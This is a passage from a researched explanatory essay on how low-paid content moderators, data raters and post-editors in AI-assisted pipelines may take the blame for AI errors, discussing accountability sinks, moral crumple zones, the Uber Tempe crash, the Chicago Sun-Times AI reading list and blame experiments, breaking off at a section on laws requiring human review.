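# Low-Paid Human Reviewers and the Blame for AI Errors in Content Pipelines

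## The people who check AI output and how they are hired

An AI-assisted content pipeline is a sequence of steps in which software produces, sorts or changes content and people check some of the results. Social media companies use such pipelines to remove posts that break their rules, AI developers use them to grade chatbot answers, and translation agencies use them to produce text in dozens of languages. The deploying organisation is the company or public body that chooses to use the AI system and sets the terms of the review. Reviewers are the people paid to check, correct, rate or approve the output. Many of them are hired on the deploying organisation's behalf by a vendor, which may be an outsourcing firm, agency or online platform.

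Critics argue that reviewers too often take the blame for AI errors they miss. They describe such jobs as accountability sinks, Dan Davies's term for arrangements into which responsibility disappears, or as moral crumple zones, Madeleine Clare Elish's term for human operators who are blamed for the failures of systems they had little control over. Whether either term fits a given workplace depends on which items reach a person, who employs that person, who decides how long each review can take, and what each party stands to lose after a mistake.

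### One item, from the machine to the audit

On a social network, a classifier, a program that learns from earlier decisions, scores a post for how likely it is to break a rule. A routing rule then either acts on the score or passes the post to a person. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that could remove near-certain violations automatically and queued less certain ones for human review. The company ordered the queue by how fast a post was spreading, how much harm it could do and how likely it was to break the rules.

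Other organisations can buy a similar arrangement ready-made. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* describes a service from Amazon's cloud business that sends an AI system's predictions to people for review, at random or when the system's confidence is low. Amazon closed the service to new customers in July 2026, but existing customers can still use it. Customers choose the reviewers, who may be workers on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, an outside vendor's staff or the customer's own employees. Customers can change the confidence threshold at any time to reach what AWS calls the "preferred balance between accuracy and cost-effectiveness".

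The deploying organisation therefore makes a spending decision when it sets the threshold. Suppose a classifier scores 100,000 posts and the threshold sends 8,000 to reviewers. If the organisation lowers the threshold to send only 3,000, it saves the cost of 5,000 checks. Some of those 5,000 posts will contain errors, and no reviewer can catch them or take the blame for them.

For each item that reaches them, reviewers keep or remove the post, correct the sentence, or score the answer. An arrangement has a human in the loop when the AI output cannot take effect until the person has acted. Many arrangements described this way are looser. For example, a post in a moderation queue may stay visible while it waits for review.

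The last step is the audit. A quality analyst or second reviewer judges a sample of the first reviewer's items again, and the share of matching decisions becomes the first reviewer's accuracy score. Software also does some of this marking. In AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026), which draws on confidential testimony from outsourced workers, a former worker under the pseudonym Vivian recalls that disagreement with an automated quality assessment could affect bonuses and shifts. If the classifier proposed the wrong label and the reviewer accepted it, the auditor records the error as the reviewer's. The deploying organisation can use the same sample to test its model, but in the workplaces AlgorithmWatch describes, the reviewer's score feeds into bonuses, discipline and contract renewals.

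### Moderators, data labellers and post-editors

Content moderators review posts, images and videos that users have reported or a classifier has flagged, and decide under the platform's rules whether each one stays. As of January 2022, partner companies employed more than 15,000 of Meta's moderators. Moderators' job titles can obscure the work they do. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five former outsourced workers use European data protection law to demand their own employment files. One of them, who had moderated content in Kenya, had a contract for a "Swahili customer representative". Moderators' decisions also serve as training data for the next classifier, so the same person may be both correcting a classifier's errors and helping to train its replacement.

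Data labellers tag the text, images and recordings that AI systems learn from. A growing share of them instead grade the output of finished chatbots, and people in the trade call them raters. For a Guardian investigation in September 2025, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a vendor for Google. The sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduces the investigation on his website, casilli.fr, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater described reading a prompt and two sample answers, choosing the answer that better fits the guidelines, and rating it for truth and for whether it cites accurate sources. Google replied that the ratings are one of many data points and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, raters do not screen individual answers before the public sees them, and it is hard to say which published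 errors a rater could have stopped.

Post-editors correct machine translations sentence by sentence, with the original text beside them. Some clients want light post-editing, which makes the translation accurate and understandable, and others want full post-editing, which should make it as good as a human translation. Many post-editors are freelancers who take jobs from translation agencies, commonly at a fraction of the agency's ordinary rate per word. Of these three groups, post-editors are the closest to a human in the loop, because the client normally receives the text only after they have finished.

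### Who sets the pay, the time and the instructions

In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study for the Dutch research group SOMO, Silva counted at least 30 companies that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms, which typically employ people or contract them directly. Others are crowdwork platforms, where self-employed workers take tasks one at a time and are paid only if the client approves the result. The vendor signs one contract with the deploying organisation and another with the reviewer, who seldom sees the first.

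The organisation that deploys the AI sets the reviewers' instructions. In December 2024, Google told its contractors that raters could no longer skip prompts on subjects they knew nothing about. Some other companies' terms also restrict where vendors' staff can work next. The Journal reported that, in a dispute at Covalen, a vendor in Dublin, the union asked Meta to drop a six-month "cooling-off" period before staff could work for Meta's other vendors.

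The vendor sets pay within a price agreed with the deploying organisation, which has more bargaining power. Silva found that a single client sometimes accounts for between 14 and 48 per cent of a vendor's revenue. When Google dropped the vendor Appen in 2024, Appen lost roughly 30 per cent of its income. A year earlier, US workers on the Google project had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it was seeking efficiency, and the timing does not prove that it dropped Appen because of the rise, but other vendors could easily conclude that it did. Clients can also raise pay by setting a minimum. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, according to casilli.fr's *New Report by AFP* (2025).

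Time per item is harder to trace. Facebook (2018) said that its reviewers had no quotas and that their pay did not depend on volume. But a manager who spoke to Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues for *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) had to enforce a quota of 50 tasks a day. Both could be true, since the statements concern different years and perhaps different clients, and a client can demand a total by a deadline and leave the vendor to divide up the work. The contracts that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered do not settle the matter, because they offered bonuses of up to 20 per cent of monthly gross salary for the "achievement of set targets" without specifying the targets.

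### What the work pays

Pay of a few hundred dollars a month is typical in Kenya. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports a survey of 57 data workers, who had earned about $200 on average in the previous month from their main platform or employer. The sample is small and dates from a period of mass layoffs. Pidoux and colleagues asked a larger group, mostly former moderators in Kenya, about their pay, and 34 of the 58 who answered had earned between $251 and $500 a month. One of the recovered Teleperformance contracts set pay at 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month for a week of at least 45 hours, or roughly $1.20 an hour.

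These wages are low by the standards of the companies at the top of the chain, but not always by local standards. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for training at the vendor Sama. Applicants who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama's delivery centre later earned 37 per cent more than the comparison group, while training alone brought no gain. According to the study, pay at the centre was about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage.

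American reviewers earn far more per hour but still struggle. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 US data workers, reports a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 per cent were paid for that time. A large part of this workforce is low-paid, but not all of it. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists rates of up to $300 an hour in December 2026 for specialists in law, medicine and finance.

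### Nominal and substantive review

Review is substantive when the person can detect an error and change the outcome, and sometimes does. It is nominal when the person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. The Google raters' accounts on casilli.fr illustrate each of these shortages. One rater's timer fell from 30 minutes a task to 15, for reading, fact-checking and rating answers of about 500 words. Another had no idea how Google would use the ratings. A writer with no medical training had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer. And when new guidelines allowed the model to repeat a racial slur that the user had typed first, raters who thought this harmful had no power to mark it as a violation. (Google said that its policies on hate speech had not changed.)

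A human in the loop may be doing either kind of review, and one reviewer may do both in a single shift. The override rate, meaning the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, can help show which kind is happening, though a low rate can also mean that the AI is usually right. The difference matters for blame because a reviewer who had the time and knowledge to catch an error but approved it anyway deserves some of the responsibility, and it is much harder to say that of someone who had neither.

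### Sanctions, and harms that are not sanctions

A sanction is any penalty that follows an error. Each party in the chain faces different ones.

| Party | Sanctions that can follow an error |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Lower accuracy score, lost bonus, unpaid correction work, no payment for rejected tasks, suspension without pay, closed account, non-renewal, dismissal, public blame, damages |
| Vendor | Withheld fees, repeat work at its own expense, loss of the contract, damages |
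| Deploying organisation | Public embarrassment, lost users or customers, damages, fines, court orders |

Sanctions against reviewers are mostly small, quick and private. A supervisor or a scoring system can impose them within days, and the worker may have no way to appeal. Sanctions against the organisation that deploys the AI are larger but slower and less certain. When Google's search summaries included advice to put glue on pizza in 2024, the company was publicly ridiculed and had to remove the odd answers by hand. Legal sanctions take years. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a suit over posts from a war that ended in 2022. The petitioners allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful content, and the case was due back in court in November 2026.

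A reviewer takes the blame for an AI error only when a particular output was wrong and the reviewer was penalized for it. Low wages, unpaid waiting, distress from violent material and layoffs harm reviewers whether or not the AI was right. Commentators who argue that reviewers take the blame for machines often rely on evidence of these other harms.

The mass layoffs of 2026 are the clearest example of job cuts that firms did not attribute to reviewers' mistakes. Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi in April after failing to keep a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Covalen warned of around 720 job losses soon after Meta announced that more advanced AI would reduce its need for vendors, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*. The Kenyan moderators' lawsuit against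 Meta is about pay, mental-health support and dismissal, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. Sama cited lawsuits when it began liquidating in November 2026, according to Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026), but a lawsuit over how a firm treated its workers does not penalize it for wrong labels.

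The word "accountability" shifts in meaning in a similar way. In IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, a writer from the labour-rights group Equidem argues that outsourcing shields technology companies by making vendors responsible for wages, trauma and the suppression of unions. That may be right, but it leaves open who bears the consequences when the AI makes a mistake.

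Cases of workers being penalized in connection with the AI's performance are rarer and smaller. The best example in AlgorithmWatch's testimony comes from a moderator using the name Aman, originally from Ethiopia's Tigray region, who reviewed material from the war there. Aman said the system began flagging very ambiguous posts, and this "affected our reviewer competencies and bonuses". Workers lost money because the software sent them items that nobody could judge quickly and the scoring treated every item as equally hard. This is one pseudonymous account, and it doesn't show whether the system had made an error or had only passed on a difficult question.

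In other cases, it is unclear why workers lost their jobs or access to work. Data labellers in Kenya say the platform Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 without paying them. Its parent company says it closed accounts for breaches of its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Unless the company discloses which rules, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was poor work, suspected fraud or a shrinking business. Employment contracts can create the same uncertainty. One of the Teleperformance contracts ran for a year and "may or may not be renewed based on business needs/performance". A moderator whose contract isn't renewed may never learn whether the vendor had lost a client or was dissatisfied with the moderator's accuracy score.

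## The argument that reviewers are there to take the blame

A moderator who loses a bonus because the software sent over impossible cases may just have a careless employer, but some critics argue that organisations keep a person in an AI-assisted content pipeline largely so that somebody can take the blame when the AI gets something wrong. The argument draws on three writers: Dan Davies, an economist who writes about how large organisations make decisions; Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation; and Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and activist. They use similar phrases but don't always mean the same thing by them.

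### Blame without power

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Davies proposes that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. He calls this the "fundamental law of accountability". Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes the passage.

A moderator may see a post in an unfamiliar dialect, a classifier's suggested label and a ten-second timer. On paper the moderator has full power over the decision because they can overrule the label, but in practice they can correct only the mistakes they can spot in ten seconds. Under Davies's rule the moderator is accountable for those mistakes, and the manager who set the timer is accountable for the rest, because the manager could have allowed sixty seconds. Much of the argument over reviewers is about whether accountability should follow the formal power to overrule the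 classifier, which an employer can cite, or the practical power to catch its mistakes, which a critic will say the timer limits.

Davies's own examples predate the current wave of AI. In one, quoted at length on the blog 250bpm, 440 ground squirrels arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in April 1999 without import papers, and airport staff put them in an industrial shredder on orders from a Dutch government department. The airline, KLM, later said that its employees had followed the order correctly but had made an "assessment mistake". Davies objects that the only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would disobey if the results looked grotesque enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to follow orders 99 per cent of the time and then act independently on the hundredth occasion. A reviewer whose AI system is usually right has a similar job, and automation bias, the tendency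 to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it harder.

### Elish's crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology's reputation.

Elish's aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected without a reliable reading. That left two fairly young pilots in control, who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus planes. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall, the loss of lift that occurs when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Neither pilot could feel through the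 controls what the other was doing. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped once the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators named the system's feedback to the crew as one cause, along with the crew's responses, communication and training. American news coverage focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane.

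Elish traces the habit of blaming pilots partly to regulation. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, although software now does most of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash happens because the handover went badly, the autopilot has still met its standard, and the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. Moderation audits work in much the same way when they count a classifier's wrong label against the reviewer who accepted it.

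Operators don't always take the blame. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients who reported pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and public, and when they seem to have had a chance to prevent it. A content reviewer almost always seems to have had that chance, because the item was on their screen.

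### The safety driver in Arizona

Elish was writing before the courts had dealt with a case that has since become the standard example. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported two months later that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in self-driving mode. Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down just before the impact, and the police came to believe that she had been streaming a television show. By then the local police chief had already told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the backup driver were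 possible.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. They later agreed to a lesser charge of endangerment, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reported. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

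This case supports the critics, up to a point. The company chose the software, disabled the brakes and put one person in the car to watch for rare emergencies, and only that person got a criminal record. But according to Motor Authority, the safety board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the main cause of the crash. The board's final report in 2019 also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages. Davies's rule would divide the responsibility, since Vasquez could have watched the road and Uber could have designed a job that did not depend on one bored person doing so. The critics' complaint is best understood as being about how much of the blame each should bear.

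### Doctorow's reverse centaur

Doctorow brought these ideas to office and creative work. In automation theory, he explains, a centaur is a person who gets help from a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine and has to keep up with it.

He gives an example from medicine in a lecture at the University of Washington, published as Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*. A hospital could give its radiologists an AI second opinion and let them slow down from 100 x-rays a day to 98 so that they can recheck the doubtful ones. Doctorow, who has cancer himself, would welcome that. But he expects the AI company to make a different offer: the hospital dismisses nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays the AI company $10 million and keeps the rest. The remaining radiologists then approve the machine's diagnoses at great speed, and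 each diagnosis carries a radiologist's signature. If the AI misses a tumour, the hospital can blame the person who signed. (The sums are Doctorow's illustration and don't come from a real contract.)

The argument depends on how long checking takes. If checking an AI's work properly takes nearly as long as doing the work, an organisation can save money only by checking badly, and a reviewer who checks badly adds little beyond signing off. If checking is quick, one person can properly supervise a lot of output. Doctorow himself gives an example of quick checking. He used a transcription model on 30 hours of podcasts to find a remark he wanted to quote, then played the original audio at that point to confirm it. He calls himself a centaur here because he decided how to use the tool. He also had a recording to check against, whereas a moderator deciding whether an ambiguous post is a threat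 has nothing comparable.

His story also begins with expensive workers whom an organisation wants to replace. Many of the reviewers in Nairobi or on crowdwork sites were low-paid from the start, and their jobs did not come from firing nine-tenths of a well-paid department. His argument about blame could still apply to them, because short time limits make their approval just as weak a check on errors.

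Doctorow's book on the subject, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, came out in June 2026. In a podcast with the same title, he told Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) that the investment bubble and the new working arrangements built on it matter more than what the technology can or can't do. This helps in thinking about review work, because the same classifier could support a careful reviewer or overwhelm a hurried one.

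### Two meanings of "accountability sink"

Doctorow borrows the phrase "accountability sink" from Davies and changes its meaning. Davies uses it for an arrangement that leaves nobody to blame. For example, an airline bumps a passenger from a flight, and the gate attendant can't reverse the decision or say who could. Some passengers shout at the attendant anyway, while the more reasonable ones see that this would be pointless and leave angry. For Davies, a sink has to stop the experience of the people affected from influencing how the system operates.

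Doctorow uses the phrase for a person who does get the blame. His radiologist is named and signs off on the work, and the hospital can discipline or dismiss them. This is much closer to Elish's moral crumple zone than to Davies's airline example.

What happens after an error shows which kind of sink is involved. If a platform wrongly deletes someone's account and the appeal produces only an automatic reply, the responsibility has vanished in Davies's sense. If the vendor also cuts the moderator's bonus, one worker has taken the blame in Doctorow's sense. Both can follow from the same mistake, because the user never learns who the moderator is or communicates with them. In either case, the complaint doesn't reach the people who set the classifier's threshold or the reviewer's time limit.

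Requiring a named person to sign off on each decision might help when nobody is answerable, but it could make things worse when the wrong person is. 250bpm describes how air traffic controller Robin Lee Wascher cleared a jet to land on an occupied runway in Los Angeles in 1991. The collision killed 35 people. Wascher immediately told her supervisor what she believed had happened and later testified in full, and nobody punished her. Investigators could then look into faulty radar, poor visibility and distracting extra duties. If they had treated Wascher as the explanation, the next controller would have faced the same conditions.

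### The summer reading list

Doctorow's most direct example for written content began on 18 May 2025, when readers of the *Chicago Sun-Times* received a 64-page section called "Heat Index", which also appeared in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. Its summer reading list had 15 books, and CBS News found that only the last five were real. 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* gave examples of the others, including *Tidewater*, a climate novel that Isabel Allende never wrote. Other pages quoted experts who appeared not to exist or who had never spoken to the writer.

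Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had written much of the section for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. He admitted that he had asked ChatGPT for the book recommendations and had not checked them. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, report that he freelanced late at night, after a day job editing and proofreading for AT&T. He said he had sometimes seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, though he did not say this was King's rate. He also said that clients who wanted this much content knew he couldn't write "48 stories or whatever it's going to be". He sent King his first draft, and King apparently accepted it without substantive changes.

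Lists like these used to take more people to produce. Jason Koebler, the 404 Media journalist who broke the story, had worked on them as an intern at the *Washington Monthly*. Doctorow, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, repeats Koebler's account that three interns compiled the lists, supervised by an experienced journalist and backed by a large fact-checking department. Buscaglia was almost the only named author of the whole insert. Doctorow concludes that Buscaglia was doing the work of dozens of people and could not have done it without AI. In Doctorow's view, the freelancer's real role was to be the AI's human in the loop, "paid to take the blame for the AI's mistakes".

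After Buscaglia submitted the draft, it should have been checked at least twice more, once at King and once at each newspaper. The marketing director of Chicago Public Media, which owns the *Sun-Times*, told 404 Media for *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the section. The company had not historically reviewed inserts from King because it assumed that King had an editorial process. The newspaper's circulation department had bought the section to save money, and Axios noted that the paper had recently cut its editorial staff by 20 per cent. Both papers printed their own logos on the cover.

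Fortune (2025) reported that King dismissed Buscaglia within days. Buscaglia had already accepted the blame in public, telling NPR that it was "on me 100 percent" (WBHM, *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). He also pointed to other causes. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* quotes him on his "AI naivety and lack of oversight".

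King told the *Sun-Times* that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of it. King's chief executive declined to comment for Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The known harm to King was some embarrassing coverage.

The newspapers suffered more harm, mostly to their reputations. The *Sun-Times* promised not to charge subscribers for the edition, according to Capitol Fax's *Sun-Times in AI flap* (2025). Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, published an apology of about 2,430 words that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval of the deal. The company then required editors to review all licensed material and label its source. The *Inquirer*'s publisher called the use of AI a serious breach of the paper's own policies and promised to investigate.

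The poorest person in the chain lost his job with King, while the people who had removed the checks mostly suffered embarrassment. This outcome fits Doctorow's account, but other parts of the story do not.

Buscaglia chose to use the chatbot. On King's account, the company had banned what he did, so it had not given him a machine and told him to approve its work. Doctorow concedes that nobody knows whether Buscaglia's boss told him to use AI. The check was not especially hard either, since anyone with a search engine could have looked up 15 titles in a few minutes, and Buscaglia himself said that the error was obvious. The time pressure came from the size of the whole job, which had dozens of pages of names, quotations and advice, each needing the same few minutes.

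A ban on AI may be a sincere rule that one person broke. But if the fee and the deadline make the work impossible without AI, the ban protects the company and leaves the risk with the writer, whatever the company intended. To tell which applies here, we would need to know how many pieces King ordered from Buscaglia, the deadlines and fees, and whether anyone at King asked how he was managing the work.

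The *Sun-Times* shared the blame with the freelancer. Readers held the paper responsible because its name was on the cover, and Bell complained that it had become the "poster child" for AI mistakes although its own staff had not written the section. Firing a low-paid reviewer may be useful to a newspaper, but blaming the reviewer is less useful for explaining the error to the public, who want to know why the newspaper relied on one tired person.

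### A senior journalist and the same mistake

Ten months later a much more powerful journalist made a similar error. Peter Vandermeersch had been editor in chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC* and head of the Irish division of the publishing group Mediahuis. By 2026 he was a Mediahuis fellow writing about journalism and society. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, found that 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter contained quotations that were AI-generated or otherwise made up. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), written by one of the people misquoted, reports that Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch. He said he had summarised reports with AI tools and trusted the summaries.

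Vandermeersch was senior and still lost his position, at least for a time, so people who are not low-paid can also miss AI errors and take the blame. His case is also easier to judge because he chose the tool, set his own schedule and had decades of experience checking quotations. Under Davies's rule, he deserved nearly all of the blame because he had nearly complete power over the outcome, although some commentators connected his mistake to publishers' enthusiasm for cutting costs with AI.

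Low pay also makes it harder to be careful and makes penalties more damaging. When a client pays by the word or item, every minute of checking lowers the worker's hourly income. Somebody who relies on the next job has little room to refuse an impossible deadline or admit that they can't meet it without AI. A suspension is humiliating for a former chief executive, but losing a client can leave a freelancer without rent money. Buscaglia talked about finding other work, perhaps as a shoe salesman.

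The argument about blame may depend most on how easily reviewers can be replaced. A vendor loses little by dismissing a reviewer on a few dollars a day, so dismissal is an easy way to show that it has dealt with a problem. Dismissing a senior employee costs money, loses institutional knowledge and draws attention to the people who appointed them. If organisations protected well-paid staff but dismissed low-paid ones for comparable errors, that would be good evidence for the critics. These two cases don't show this, because both men were penalised and the companies are different. A comparison within one organisation would be more useful. Press Gazette describes *The Wall Street Journal* defending a column that a billionaire investor had written with undisclosed help from AI, but the complaint was about disclosure, not invented facts.

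### Experiments on who gets blamed

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of delegation from other differences between companies. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) had people play a game in groups of four. The first player could choose a fair division, with five points for everybody, or an unfair one that gave nine points each to the first and second players and one point each to the other two. The first player could also delegate the choice to the second player. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay to take points away from the rest of the group. The player who chose the unfair division received most of the punishment, even when the first player had delegated the choice. First players also delegated considerably more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that some of them delegated to avoid it.

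Coffman (2011) found a similar effect in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*. In these games an outside player could punish someone who had kept money from a poorer player. The outsiders punished less when an intermediary stood between the two, even if the intermediary was passive and the arrangement left the poorest player with less. They could see the whole chain, which suggests that the public might also be more lenient toward a company that works through a chain of vendors, even when the chain is visible.

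Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. Each driver could be a human or a machine, and one was in control while the other could intervene. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made errors, people blamed the machine less. A reviewer who accepts a classifier's wrong label is in a similar situation, since the classifier made the first mistake and the reviewer made the second. The finding is a reason to expect outsiders to underestimate faults in the AI.

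The fourth experiment measured how responsible the overseers themselves feel. For *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) recruited people online and analysed answers from 274 of them. Each participant supervised a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. Every flight ran into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick a response from a list of six. Some participants could choose any of the six, while for others the software blocked all but four, two or one, on the grounds that the rest were unsafe. The researchers made the last flight crash whatever the participant did, then asked participants to rate their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

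Participants with only one option felt less responsible than all the others. They also made better decisions in the first nine flights, because the option the software left them was always the right one. Faas and colleagues found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when they had two, four or six options. Participants could reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

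Two buttons were therefore enough to make people feel responsible. Most moderators have two buttons, "keep" and "remove", so they may feel that a mistake was theirs even if the time limit gave them little chance to avoid it. Buscaglia's "100 percent" might be an example, although his choice was freer than the moderators'. The researchers call this kind of design a pseudo-choice and warn that oversight built on it should not count as effective.

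People with a single option felt less responsible, but they did not hold the developer more responsible. Some of the responsibility disappeared, as in Davies's kind of sink, whereas in Bartling and Fischbacher's game it moved to somebody else, as in Doctorow's. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the organisation that had chosen to use the drone, so we can't tell from their study whether participants would have blamed that organisation.

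The delegation games isolate a real human tendency that probably exists outside the laboratory too, but they differ from firms' use of reviewers in several ways. A reviewer with ten seconds and no context lacks the free choice between fair and unfair that the second player had in Bartling and Fischbacher's game. Observers who knew about the ten seconds might be more lenient, but in practice they rarely know. Laboratory players also meet once, for small stakes, whereas a platform and its vendor have a contract to renew, and regulators and journalists can investigate a large company for years.

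The biggest difference is who punishes. In the games, the person who was harmed or a neutral outsider decides. In a content pipeline, the person who decides whether to dock a reviewer's pay usually works for the vendor, which has its own contract to protect. None of the four experiments studied that decision. They help explain why the public might accept a reviewer as the culprit, but they don't show whether employers select reviewers for that role.

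### From effect to purpose

The main objection to this view is that it infers a purpose from an effect. Goalkeepers get much of the blame when a team concedes goals, but clubs don't sign them to have someone to blame. Organisations have ordinary reasons to hire reviewers, who can catch some of a classifier's mistakes and whose corrections help train the next model. Low-paid reviewers also do little to protect an organisation from legal claims, since no claimant could recover a large sum from someone earning $230 a month.

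Elish's 2019 paper leaves open whether the human is meant to take the blame, saying that the human may become a crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally". A summary of an earlier version, University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, describes the human as a component that "is intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 wording is easier to defend. Doctorow makes the bolder claim that the purpose of the job is to take the blame.

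He could reply that an arrangement can serve a purpose without anyone having planned it. Suppose ten companies set review times more or less at random. Those with the shortest times save the most money, and if the reviewers take the penalties for the extra errors, those companies have no reason to change. After a few years, short review times are normal in the industry. No manager planned for reviewers to take the blame, but the practice has lasted because they do. This is plausible, but it also needs evidence, above all that penalising reviewers really does spare the organisation some of the harm from errors.

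Managers may also know about a danger and leave it alone. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) review disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and argue that people inside the organisations usually knew about the hazards but that money, deadlines and internal politics kept them from acting. Similarly, a company might know that its reviewers are missing errors and carry on because it is cheaper, with no wish to punish them. That would be worse than not knowing, but it would not mean the company had hired the reviewers to be scapegoats.

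Internal records could separate these possibilities. Suppose a platform's own tests showed that reviewers needed 40 seconds to catch most of the classifier's errors, and managers then set a 15-second limit and kept the penalty for missed errors. That would prove that managers knowingly penalized reviewers for the effects of a decision the reviewers had not made. Proving that blame was the reason for having reviewers would take more. A sales pitch or an email that presents the human signature as protection would be strong evidence. So would a company's choice to place reviewers where its legal exposure is greatest, even though they would catch more errors elsewhere, or to turn down a cheaper and more accurate safeguard because it would leave no individual to answer for mistakes.

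Neglect would leave different evidence. Nobody would have measured how long a proper check takes or how often reviewers overrule the machine. The rules on AI would be missing or unfinished. Managers would be surprised when an error came out, and they would then change the process, not just the person. The *Sun-Times* looks like a case of neglect because it had only a draft AI policy, trusted a supplier without checking, and introduced a review of licensed content soon after the scandal.

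Uber had more warning, because engineers had known for decades that people are bad at watching automated systems for rare failures. By relying on a single driver, it at least disregarded a known hazard, but the safety board criticised it for poor supervision, which does not show that it planned to shift the blame. King Features is the hardest to judge, because its policy and its dismissal of Buscaglia are public but its instructions to him are not. An organisation might deserve to pay for a bad arrangement whatever its managers intended, and the case for making it pay rests on incentives rather than motives.

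## The argument for requiring human review, and the laws that require it

European lawmakers have mostly treated the human reviewer as a safeguard. Some of their laws require an organisation to have a person review its software's output before that output affects anyone. Others exempt the organisation from a duty if it does so, which gives it a reason to claim human involvement even when the person did very little. Regulators and judges have therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must do for the review to count.

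### Why regulators want a person involved

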